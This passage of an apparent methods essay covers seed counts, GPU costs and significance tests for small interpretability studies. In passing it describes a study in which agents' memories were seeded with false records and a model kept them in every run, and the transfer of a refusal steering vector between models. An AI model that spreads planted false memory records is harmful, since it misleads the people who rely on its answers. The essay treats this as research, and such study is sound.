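At a stricter threshold of 95%, some of the five seeds needed two heads and others three. This may not reflect a difference in mechanism, because the threshold separates a set of heads that succeeds 94.9% of the time from one that succeeds 95.1% of the time. In one language model, the required number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. A difference of one head between seeds may therefore be no larger than the difference between two checkpoints of the same run. Reporting the success rate of the best pair and the best trio for each seed would avoid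 the sharp cutoff.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with three million weights from four seeds and mapped how its heads respond to different kinds of token, such as numbers, brackets and the starts of words. They described the maps and their development during training as "remarkably similar" across seeds. This is a visual judgement of two-dimensional pictures, so it is weaker evidence of repeated structure than the head counts.

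### What a few seeds can expect to reproduce

Behaviour looks more stable than components partly because of how researchers measure each. Models that all score about 99% on a task have almost no room to differ in accuracy, whereas there are millions of ways to choose five heads from 128. Behaviour varies more on less familiar inputs. On a harder version of the memory task, with longer gaps and distracting text, Xu's first model scored only 33% and the second scored 66%. Fine detail can also be reproducible, as with the stable half of the SAE features in GPT-2.

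With those qualifications, the secret-code task gives a rough guide to what will survive retraining from scratch:

| Level | Claim | Likely result with a new training seed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model can repeat the code | Repeats, apart from an occasional failed run |
| Function | A few heads carry the code to the answer, and ablating them hurts accuracy | Usually repeats |
| Position | Those heads are in layer 0 | May change |
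| Identity | They are heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | Matches only by chance |

A study with a few seeds should therefore make its main claim about behaviour or function. It can report the layer for each seed, since the layer may change between seeds, as it did for Trott's previous-token heads.

To test a functional claim, the researcher has to repeat the whole search on each new model. Head numbering is arbitrary, so ablating the original model's heads in a retrained one tests only whether heads with the same numbers happen to do the same job. SAE features and steering vectors also have to be found again, because the old directions have no particular meaning in a model trained from new initial weights.

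Fine-tuning runs with different seeds can start from the same pretrained weights, so head 6 in layer 3 begins as the same head in every run, and a steering vector from one fine-tuned model may still work in another. Heads and directions probably agree better across fine-tuning seeds than across the models described here, but van der Wal, Xu, He, Wang and their colleagues all compared models that began from different initial weights. A researcher who fine-tunes OLMo2-1B five times can test this with little compute by adding the steering vector from each model to all five models. If a vector works only in the model it came from, the procedure may be reproducible even though the direction it finds is not.

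## What a small budget buys, and how cost decides which experiments are run

At late-2026 rental prices, fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model with five training seeds costs a dollar or two in GPU time, while pretraining one such model costs thousands. A small budget therefore affects which questions a researcher asks, as well as how often they can repeat an experiment.

### The price of an hour

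Researchers without their own hardware usually rent GPUs by the hour, commonly NVIDIA's A100 or the faster H100. In November 2026, Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* listed the cheapest version of the A100 at $2.09 an hour and of the H100 at $2.89, or $1.19 and $1.99 on its "Community Cloud". Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median advertised price across providers at $1.94 for the A100 and $3.92 for the H100.

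Advertised prices can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, though the two measures cover different providers and dates. Prices also change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise in H100 rental prices since January. Jobs that save their progress can use interruptible "spot" rentals, which Sarı found to be about 46% cheaper for GPUs of this generation.

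For planning, $2 per A100-hour is a reasonable round figure. The next step is to estimate how many hours a job takes. Reading one token takes a model about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to change the weights costs roughly twice as much as reading:

reading: operations = 2 × weights × tokens

training: operations = 6 × weights × tokens

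An A100 is rated at about 310 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats, but real programs run well below that speed. At 40% of the rated speed, one A100-hour provides about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Pythia's developers trained each model on about 300 billion tokens. For a model with one billion weights, that takes 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 4,000 A100-hours, and costs about $8,000.

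In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few training steps of Pythia-1B on various GPUs and extrapolated to the full run. With default software settings, four A100s would need 41 days, or 3,936 GPU-hours, which is very close to the estimate above. With the best settings they found, the run would take 18 days and cost about $3,500. That would require running the chips at more than 80% of their rated speed, so it is safer to treat these figures as a best case.

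### A price list

Some interpretability methods cost almost nothing and others cost more than training a small model. The search for a circuit is a good example. In exact patching, the program replaces the signal on one edge with the signal from a different prompt and measures how the output changes. If it runs every prompt with the edge intact and again with the edge replaced, the search takes

2 × edges × prompts

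forward passes, each of which reads one prompt. (Storing the intact results would save almost half of them.) GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when each attention head's three inputs count separately, so 100 prompts require about 6.5 million passes. At 20 tokens per prompt, that is only about four minutes of A100 time on paper, because the model has just 124 million weights.

A model with eight billion weights in 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million edges. Each pass requires about 65 times as much compute, so the same search takes about 230 hours.

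Approximate patching estimates the effects of all the edges at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, equivalent to about four forward passes. It therefore reduces compute by a factor of half the number of edges, or about 800,000 for the larger model. Its estimates are noisier, as Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

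| Job | Assumptions | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a prompt set with a 1B model | 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens | 0.004 | 1 cent |
| Fit a probe | The same reading, then seconds on an ordinary processor | 0.004 | 1 cent |
| Approximate patching, 8B model | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 0.0003 | Under 1 cent |
| Exact patching, GPT-2 small | The same number and length of prompts | 0.07 | 14 cents |
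| Exact patching, 8B model | The same number and length of prompts | 230 | $450 |
| LoRA fine-tune, 1B model | 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, read three times | 0.13 | 27 cents |
| LoRA fine-tune, 8B model | The same examples | 1.1 | $2 |
| SAE on Pythia-160M | 33,000 features, 8 billion tokens | 11 | $22 |
| SAE on an 8B model | 131,000 features, 8 billion tokens | 400 | $800 |
| Pretrain a 50M model | 1 billion tokens | 0.7 | $1.30 |
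| Pretrain a 1B model | 300 billion tokens | 4,000 | $8,000 |

These figures are calculated, not measured. The LoRA rows use four operations per weight instead of six because LoRA training doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The smaller SAE matches the size and training data that Paulo and Belrose used. It has about 50 million weights, and training it takes about as much compute as running Pythia-160M to produce the activations.

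Each additional seed costs about $11 instead of $22 if the SAEs share one set of activations, but they must then all be trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to vary only the initial weights.

Actual bills will be higher than these prices, which all assume that the job works the first time. For the cheapest jobs, loading the model takes longer than the computation. Generating text is also much slower than processing it, because the model produces one token at a time.

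### What researchers have

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing power available to them for a project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Respondents mostly relied on their institutions' machines, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting two or three days for a GPU.

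The survey is more than two years old and recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so it gives only a rough picture. But it shows that many academics face a limit on GPU time rather than money. Four A100s for five days provide 480 GPU-hours. According to the price list, that is enough for more than 400 LoRA fine-tunes of an 8B model, about 40 SAEs on Pythia-160M or one SAE on an 8B model, but only 12% of the pretraining run for a 1B model.

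Independent researchers may have much less. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce a published world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. The test environment was two rooms joined by a door. Singh trained four models on rented GPUs for about six dollars per model, did all the testing on a laptop, and used one seed throughout.

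The original paper specified ten epochs, or passes through the training data, but the published code was set to 100. Singh trained for ten because 100 was over budget. If cost is proportional to the number of epochs, one 100-epoch run would have cost about $60, as much as ten more ten-epoch runs with different seeds.

Singh changed the training settings between the four models, partly to correct mistakes, so they were not four seeds of one recipe. The published configuration files left out four details of how to prepare the data, and a fault in the test images invalidated the planning results for three of the models. A small budget therefore has to cover debugging before it can cover repeat runs.

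Singh had also registered one prediction in advance. With distances matched, the model was better at reaching goals in the same room than goals in the other room, by 39.1 percentage points (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). When Singh changed the scaling of the actions, the advantage shrank to 12.7 points. On a second model, trained with different settings, it was −6.4 points. Because the settings differed, the reversal doesn't measure variation between seeds, but it does show that a tiny p-value from many tests of one model is weak evidence about another model.

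Because of cost, Singh also left one of the main findings unexplained. Of three models, the one that was worst at predicting the next step was the best at reaching distant goals. With the longer time limit, it succeeded 80% of the time, against 14% and 26% for the others. But it received one past frame at a time, while the others received three, and this difference could also explain the result. Testing that would have required training matched models that differed in only one respect, which the budget did not allow.

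### How cost selects the questions

Cost seems to shape what small studies investigate in four ways. This is partly an inference from the price list, because publications rarely mention experiments that researchers considered and dropped.

Researchers with small budgets tend to study released models instead of training new ones. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% of respondents used GPUs for model analysis and 17% for pretraining models with fewer than one billion weights. Most respondents wanted to run more expensive experiments than their hardware allowed, though they may also have been more interested in analysis. Researchers can use a released model to find out which attention heads carry a name to the end of a sentence, but to learn why training produced those heads, they usually need many versions of the model, from different points in training or from altered training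 runs.

Researchers with small compute budgets study small models instead of large ones, especially when a method tests every component separately. The exact search above takes about 3,000 times as much compute on the 8B model as on GPT-2 small. Memory is another limit. In 16-bit format, an 8B model's weights take up 16 gigabytes, which leaves little room for activations and gradients on the 24-gigabyte cards that many academics use.

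A small budget pushes researchers toward tasks with one correct answer and away from open-ended ones. In the task about Mary and John, the program runs the model once on about 20 tokens and checks the probability of "Mary". To test whether a steering vector changes a model's advice, it may have to generate hundreds of tokens per prompt, with and without the vector, and then run a second model to grade them. Approximate patching also needs a score that changes smoothly with the activations, so it works with the probability of "Mary" but not with a grader's yes or no. As a result, researchers have much more detailed accounts of how models complete simple sentences than of how they give advice or keep up a deception.

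Researchers on a small budget usually cut additional seeds first. A second seed takes as much compute as the first, but at best it repeats a finding they already have, while a new experiment might produce a new one. Szablewski and colleagues, for example, skipped the repeat training runs for two of their three habits.

Five LoRA fine-tunes of an 8B model cost about $11, so GPU prices are a weak reason to skip extra fine-tuning seeds. The researcher's time is often the bigger constraint, because each new model needs its own search for heads or features. Automating the whole analysis before looking at the first result makes later seeds much faster to analyze.

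Cost doesn't explain every choice of model. Approximate patching of an 8B model costs less than a cent, yet much circuit research still uses GPT-2 small, partly because the code already exists and researchers can compare their results with earlier ones.

### Is modest compute enough?

Many interpretability researchers see the low cost of entry as a strength of the field. A beginner can build a steering vector from a few dozen prompts, see the result within minutes and try something else. Public model organisms and SAEs let researchers study unusual behaviour without training anything. On this view, a shortage of good ideas and careful checks holds back more projects than a shortage of GPUs.

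Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI must study training as well as finished models. It should be able to predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when training goes wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the desired properties. An explanation of the training process can also apply to every model that process produces.

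Neurons that respond to a single class of input looked like a promising way to understand networks, but later studies found that they harmed performance and were left over from an early stage of training. Someone who looked only at the finished network could easily mistake them for an important part of how it works. Researchers also noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. They did new training runs in which they changed when the representation appeared, and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

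Biderman and colleagues answer four objections, including the claim that engineering can advance without theory, but they don't discuss whether small groups can afford this kind of research. According to the price list, training 300 models with 50 million weights each, on one billion tokens, would cost about $400. A small group can therefore afford to run experiments on training, but it usually can't check whether the results hold for models a hundred times larger.

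A small compute budget can support claims about how a particular released model works, and often claims about fine-tuning. On such a budget, claims about how large models develop their mechanisms depend on someone else having already paid for suitable training runs.

### Reusing other people's training runs

A small study can save more money by using released models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) than by any change to its method. Training the nine additional seeds of the largest PolyPythias model would cost about $22,000 at the best speed Khandelwal and colleagues measured, but anyone can download them for free.

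Testing a released model can also reveal mistakes before a researcher pays for training. Singh ran the original world model through the new testing code. It reached 84% of goals with the settings in the published code, close to the roughly 87% reported, but only 14% with the settings in the paper's appendix. The model also performed badly when Singh's code prepared its inputs incorrectly, which exposed one of the undocumented details.

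But researchers who reuse a model also inherit choices that its developers may not have documented. Gemma Scope is a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on different layers of its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose report, citing personal communication with DeepMind's interpretability team, that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

The shared seed matters for studies that compare layers. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers and found good agreement. The model may carry the same features from one layer to the next, but the agreement could also come from initialisation. Two SAEs of the same size with the same seed start with identical weights, so each feature begins in the same direction in both. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, because each layer only adds to the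 residual stream, so the two copies of a feature may stay close together during training. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

A researcher could test whether sharing a seed makes SAEs on neighbouring layers more similar by training SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-160M, with two seeds per layer. The four SAEs would cost about $90. If pairs from different layers match much better when they share a seed, the common starting point accounts for part of the match. More Gemma Scope SAEs with the same seed could not answer this question because they would provide no different-seed pairs for comparison.

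## Testing a difference with three, five or ten seeds

Researchers who repeat an experiment often stop at three, five or ten seeds per condition. With three, a comparison of averages reliably detects a difference only if it is at least about three times the spread between seeds. With ten, that threshold falls to about 1.3 times the spread.

### Intervals from a few results

For results from a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the 95% interval around an average is

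mean ± t × s/√n

where n is the number of seeds, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is the multiplier introduced earlier, which grows as n shrinks.

| Seeds | t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s |

Going from three seeds to five halves the width of the 95% confidence interval, mostly because the t multiplier is smaller. Using 1.96 with five seeds, as if the spread were known exactly, makes the interval about 30% too narrow.

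The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* repeats a prominent interpretability experiment with three seeds. Distributed alignment search looks for a part of a model's activations that plays the role of a variable, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, in a simple algorithm. The method copies that part from one input's run into another's and checks whether the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For a fine-tuned BERT model, the share of matching answers with the three seeds was 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952.

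The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.042, so the interval runs from about 0.80 to 1.01. No score can exceed 1, so the normal assumption must be wrong this close to the maximum. Cutting the interval off at 1 would hide the problem without correcting the lower end. It is better to convert each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no maximum, compute the interval on that scale and convert back. This gives 0.72 to 0.98. Three results are too few to show which scale is right, so the researcher should choose one before seeing them.

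In this case the choice doesn't affect the main conclusion. The method scored at most 0.393 on a BERT model with random weights and 0.507 with shuffled target answers, well below either interval. But the post compares these controls with the best seed, 0.952, instead of the average. On average, the best of three normally distributed results lies 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of ten lies 1.54 above.

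Krishnamachari recommends showing the interval for the difference between two conditions, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. With five seeds per condition and the same standard deviation s in each, the separate 95% intervals overlap until the averages are about 2.5 s apart. The 95% interval for the difference has a half-width of 1.46 s, so it excludes zero once the averages are further apart than that.

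Someone with only one run per condition may be able to use a published estimate of the spread. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports five scores for one released SAE on each of several benchmarks. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores on a benchmark, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Two SAEs therefore differ convincingly only if their scores are at least 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.9 s, apart. That is 0.008 on a probing benchmark and 0.09 on one for removing spurious correlations. These thresholds account only for random variation in scoring, so a larger difference can show that one released SAE scores higher than another, but not that its training recipe is better.

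### The smallest p-value an exact test can give

An exact permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution. Suppose vectors from three models fine-tuned on one dataset raise mentions of Italian food by 4, 5 and 6 points, and vectors from three models fine-tuned on another raise them by 7, 8 and 9. If the dataset made no difference, any three of the six results would be equally likely to have come from the second dataset. There are 20 ways to choose three results from six, and only one picks the three highest, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The two-sided p-value also counts the opposite arrangement, so it is 0.10. A larger gap between the datasets would not lower either p-value.

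When results come in pairs, such as the same fine-tuned model with and without the vector, the test uses the difference within each pair. If the vector has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2ⁿ patterns of signs for n pairs are equally likely.

| Seeds per condition | Smallest two-sided p, separate groups | Smallest two-sided p, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
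| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

A two-sided result below 0.05 thus requires four seeds per group or six pairs. The five changes in the earlier steering example, 0, 4, 6, 8 and 12 points, gave p = 0.04 in a t-test. In the sign-flip test they give 4/32, or 0.125, because four of the 32 patterns produce a total as far from zero as the real one. (Changing the sign of the zero makes no difference.)

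Testing several differences at once makes the requirement stricter. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses seven paired seeds for 24 comparisons, a number set by the compute budget. Holm's correction, which limits false alarms across the whole set, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, or 0.002. Seven pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.016, so none of the 24 differences could have passed, even if all seven seeds agreed. With ten pairs, a difference could have passed.

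A t-test can give much smaller p-values than the exact test because it also uses the size of the gap relative to the spread. For the two fine-tuning datasets above, it gives 0.02. If the second dataset had produced 14, 15 and 16 points, the t-test would have given 0.00025, while the exact test would still have given 0.10. But the t-test assumes that results follow a normal distribution, which determines how rare extreme results are. Three results are too few to check this assumption, and trained models sometimes violate it. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias models had unstable training runs, which suggests a mixture of successful and failed runs rather than one bell curve.

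Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement-learning program. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031, a false alarm at a threshold of 0.05. That threshold should produce one false alarm in every 20 such comparisons, but the test gave slightly more when they repeatedly drew two small groups from 42 runs of one program. They suspect this happened because the results had two peaks instead of one.

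*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that the sign-flip test, though exact, assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero, not just that they average zero. Suppose an intervention raises a score by 1 point in 90% of runs and lowers it by 9 points in the other 10%. Its average effect is zero, but there is a 53% chance that six runs will all show a gain, in which case the test gives p = 0.03. A t-test on those runs would also wrongly indicate an average effect.

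Some researchers treat the lower limit on the exact test's p-value as a safeguard. In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes, using three shared seeds. Du accepts an improvement only if a sign-flip test gives p < 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lies above zero. One change to the text classifier produced an average gain of 1.03 points. An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, while the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24, approximating the exact value of 0.25.

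With three seeds, this rule could not have accepted any gain, even one of 50 points, yet Du counts it as a strength that the rule never accepted one. Five pairs still can't give a p-value below 0.0625, though Du expects the rule to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) handles three seeds better, by stating that the sign test's p-value can't go below 0.25 and reporting a t-interval next to it.

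With three seeds per condition, a two-sided claim of significance depends entirely on the assumption that the results are normally distributed. With four seeds per group or six pairs, a researcher can run both tests and see whether they agree.

### Why a bootstrap fails with three results

The bootstrap resamples the results with replacement. Three results give 27 equally likely draws but only ten distinct resamples, because order doesn't matter. One draw, or 3.7% of the total, is the lowest result three times, and another is the highest three times. A standard 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from the lowest result to the highest. For the alignment scores, the interval is 0.87 to 0.95, about 40% as wide as the t-interval.

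If the distribution is symmetric, such a "95%" interval from three results misses the true mean 25% of the time instead of 5%. The mean of a symmetric distribution equals its median, so each result has an even chance of falling above it. The interval misses when all three results fall on the same side, which happens a quarter of the time (2 × 1/8).

Adjusting the method for skew, as Du did, adds no information beyond the three values. For Du's text classifier, the lower end of the interval was 0.76 points, exactly the gain Du reports for a single run.

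The bootstrap works better with five results but still gives too many false alarms. When Colas and colleagues compared two different programs with five runs each, Welch's test gave p = 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero. In their experiment with identical programs, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time at this sample size. They recommend using it only with 20 or more runs. Krishnamachari prefers the t-interval for fewer than about eight runs.

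### How many seeds a difference requires

Suppose two conditions have n seeds each, the same standard deviation s, and true averages that differ by D. The observed difference varies around D with a standard error of s√(2/n). To pass a two-sided test at 0.05, it must be at least z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, D must lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

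D = (z₁ + z₂) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of seeds per condition:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² s²/D² ≈ 15.7 × (s/D)²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of seeds.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per condition, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference nearly 100. Verma warns that s must be the variation between seeds, because using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited test set, would give a meaningless answer.

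The formula treats s as known, which makes it too optimistic for very small studies. The last column of this table allows for estimating s from the same few results:

| Seeds per condition | Detectable difference by the formula | Detectable difference with a t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 s | 3.1 s |
| 5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s |
| 10 | 1.25 s | 1.3 s |

In the steering example, s was about 4.5 points. With a spread that size, comparing two fine-tuning datasets with five seeds each would reliably detect a difference of about 9 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 36 seeds per dataset, or more if the first five seeds understated the spread. At 27 cents per LoRA fine-tune of a 1B model, those 72 runs would cost about $20. Training 72 SAEs on an 8B model would cost more than $57,000, so a researcher who can't afford that should plan to claim only large differences.

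Reducing the standard deviation, s, can take less compute than adding seeds. Verma found that training in a 4-bit number format cut s to about a third, which lowered the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. But changing the format also changes the models under study, and Verma withdrew an earlier claim, based on one seed, that the format did not reduce quality. Testing each model on more prompts is safer, but it reduces only the part of s that comes from measurement.

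### When shared seeds help

Two runs with the same seed may share some of their luck. If both conditions have standard deviation s, and their results have correlation ρ across seeds, the difference within a pair has variance

2s²(1 − ρ)

The number of seeds required falls in proportion to 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 halves it, a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth, and a correlation of zero saves nothing. If the researcher already knows the standard deviation of the paired differences, s_d, Krishnamachari's version of the formula gives n ≈ 8 × (s_d/D)² pairs. (One figure caption in that tutorial says a difference of 0.2 s_d takes nearly 80 pairs, but the formula gives about 200.)

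Pairing can also widen the interval, because it leaves fewer values from which to estimate the spread. Three pairs provide only three differences, so the multiplier is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three. Pairing three seeds therefore narrows the interval only if ρ is above about 0.58. The threshold is about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.14 with ten.

The correlation is likely to be high when both conditions use the same trained model, such as when comparing steered and unsteered answers from one fine-tuned model, or two ways of extracting a vector from it. Shared data can also raise the correlation. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) uses a paired test over 50 seeds because both learning algorithms train and evaluate on the same data splits at each seed.

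Using the same seed number does not guarantee that two runs share the same random choices. Seed 3 in OLMo and seed 3 in Gemma fill matrices of different shapes and shuffle data separately, so the two runs share only the seed number. Krishnamachari explains that even two versions of one program stop using the same random numbers for the same steps once one version uses more of them than the other. Generating the shared random choices once and reusing them solves this problem. In a fine-tuning study, that means saving the starting LoRA matrices and the order of the examples, then loading both in each condition.

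Even then, rounding on the GPU can make the paired runs diverge. By contrast, when Du checked for false alarms by comparing a model with an identical copy trained on the same seed, the difference was exactly zero every time. That shows the program was reproducible, but it doesn't measure how often the test would find a difference between independent runs.

The researcher should choose between a paired and an unpaired test based on the experiment's design, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false positive rate.

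### Why significant differences tend to shrink

Suppose the true difference between two conditions equals one standard deviation across seeds. With three seeds per condition, the observed difference must be at least about 2.3 standard deviations to pass a t-test, unless the six results happen to understate the spread. Most studies of this size will miss the difference, and most that detect it will do so because chance made it look larger.

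| Seeds per condition | Chance of a significant result | Average size of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | About 2 s |
| 5 | 29% | 1.7 s |
| 10 | 56% | 1.3 s |

The true difference is 1 s in every row. When a three-seed study gives a significant result, the estimated difference is on average twice the true one, but only about one in a hundred of these results has the wrong sign.

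In *Replication Failure and Trivial Baselines in Road-Level Crash Prediction*, Patel (2026) compared a new network for predicting where road crashes will occur with a published one, first using one seed and then averaging over five. The new network stayed ahead in the London boroughs of Lambeth and Westminster, but its advantage fell from 18.5 to 9.6 percentage points in Lambeth and rose from 8.0 to 13.6 in Westminster. A single seed can overstate or understate a difference, and the upward bias appears only when researchers select the impressive results. In each of three boroughs, the published network's scores ranged over at least 18 points from seed to seed, so one run could not have reliably measured the size of the advantage.

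The direction of a small effect can depend on the seed. When Patel extended the crash history from five years to nine, the changes in accuracy in Lambeth for five seeds were +0.3, +1.5, −0.7, −1.8 and −1.6 points.

The comparison of training-set sizes in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* shows how a few lucky and unlucky runs can look like a trend. The model had to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. With the original seed, its error rate was 4.9% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600, so more data seemed to help steadily. With three new seeds, the average error was 4.0% at the first two sizes and 4.1% at the third. The 3.5% run had the lowest error of all sixteen runs, which covered every seed and a fourth training-set size.

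With the new seeds, going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples changed the error by −0.1, +0.5 and −0.1 points, an average of +0.1 with an interval from −0.8 to +1.0. This rules out an average improvement as large as the original seed's 1.4 points, but an improvement of half a point is still possible, so the new seeds don't prove that the amount of data has no effect. The original seed has to be left out of this calculation because its results first suggested the trend.

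Pairing the runs did not reduce the noise here. The three differences had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, slightly more than the 0.33 expected from unrelated runs, though three pairs give only a rough estimate. The paired runs may have had little in common beyond their starting weights, because a larger training set also changes the order of the examples and the number of training steps.

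## Spread, rare outcomes and the absence of an effect

Researchers running small studies often claim that something can happen, that a method worked on every seed, that results vary little or that an intervention has no effect. One trained model can be enough to show that something can happen, but the other claims usually require more seeds than comparing two averages does.

### One case for or against

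Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave Pythia models a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and checked whether each model continued it correctly. They tested ten training seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. At the smaller sizes, the models trained from some seeds never learned the task. One such failure is enough to disprove the claim that the Pythia recipe always produces this ability at that size.

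One positive case refutes a claim that something never happens in the same way, but only if the result is reliable in the model where it was found. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers and tested whether it could then solve mathematics problems it couldn't solve before. One published rule counts a problem as newly solved if the original model fails in every attempt, here 128, and the trained model succeeds at least once. Xu and colleagues also tested the original model twice, without training it in between, and applied the same rule. The model appeared to gain 7 of 25 problems, each with exactly one correct answer in 128 attempts.

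One correct answer refutes the claim that the model never solves a problem, but a researcher also needs a control to show that training made the difference.

### Success on every seed

If a method works on a fraction p of all seeds, then n independent seeds all succeed with probability pⁿ. A one-sided 95% bound rules out every p that would produce such a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate it leaves is the one where pⁿ = 0.05, so

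p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

In the study by He and colleagues, one pair of attention heads was enough to switch the answer in each of the five retrained models. This result is compatible with a training recipe that produces such a pair in barely more than half of new models.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. With all three seeds, the model collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. They conclude that the configuration causes the collapse and the seed affects only its timing. They may well be right, but three collapses in three runs don't rule out that most runs with this configuration would survive.

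Getting the same outcome in every run is more informative when the claim being tested sets a lower threshold. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that save their answers in a memory and consult it later. The memory began with nine false records out of ten, and they tested whether the agent would clear the errors or multiply them. They predicted that large commercial models would end with a mostly false memory in fewer than half of all runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 20 runs, which puts its rate above 86%. Five out of five would have been enough to reject a rate below one half.

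The bound assumes that the researcher defined success before seeing the results and kept every run. Restarting a run that "went wrong" and leaving it out of the count makes the bound meaningless.

### Outcomes that a few seeds miss

An outcome that occurs in a fraction q of runs is absent from all of n seeds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the outcome | Missed by 3 seeds | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
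|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |

Baherwani and colleagues found that models learned the repetition task with all ten seeds at both 160 million and 410 million weights. At each size, ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in new runs.

Researchers often report the lowest and highest of their results as if new runs would fall between them. Suppose someone ranks n + 1 independent runs by score. The newest run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, so the chance that it is either the highest or the lowest is

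2/(n + 1)

The chance that a new run falls outside the range of the earlier ones is 50% after three runs, 33% after five and 18% after ten. The calculation assumes only that the runs are independent draws from the same recipe and that no two give the same result, so it holds even if the distribution isn't bell-shaped.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, ran enough repetitions to show the poor results as well as the typical ones. They took a refusal direction, a steering vector that makes a model refuse requests, from one model and transferred it to another. They did this with a linear map fitted to both models' activations on the same unlabelled prompts. They measured recovery, which is the effect of the transferred direction as a percentage of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction.

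In one version, the map's training data included 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts as well as ordinary questions. Armstrong and colleagues tested this version on 100 pairs of models with five seeds each. Over these 500 runs, average recovery was 102%, the 5th percentile was 89% and the minimum was 44%. About 3% of runs recovered less than 80%, so three runs picked at random would have a 91% chance of including none of them.

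Six of the eight weakest runs had the same target model, Llama-3.2-1B. That model's own direction raised refusals by only about 50 percentage points, so a given shortfall is a larger share of the total than in most other models. A researcher who chose different targets might have seen no weak runs. With 256 prompts of each kind instead of 16, the minimum rose to 67%.

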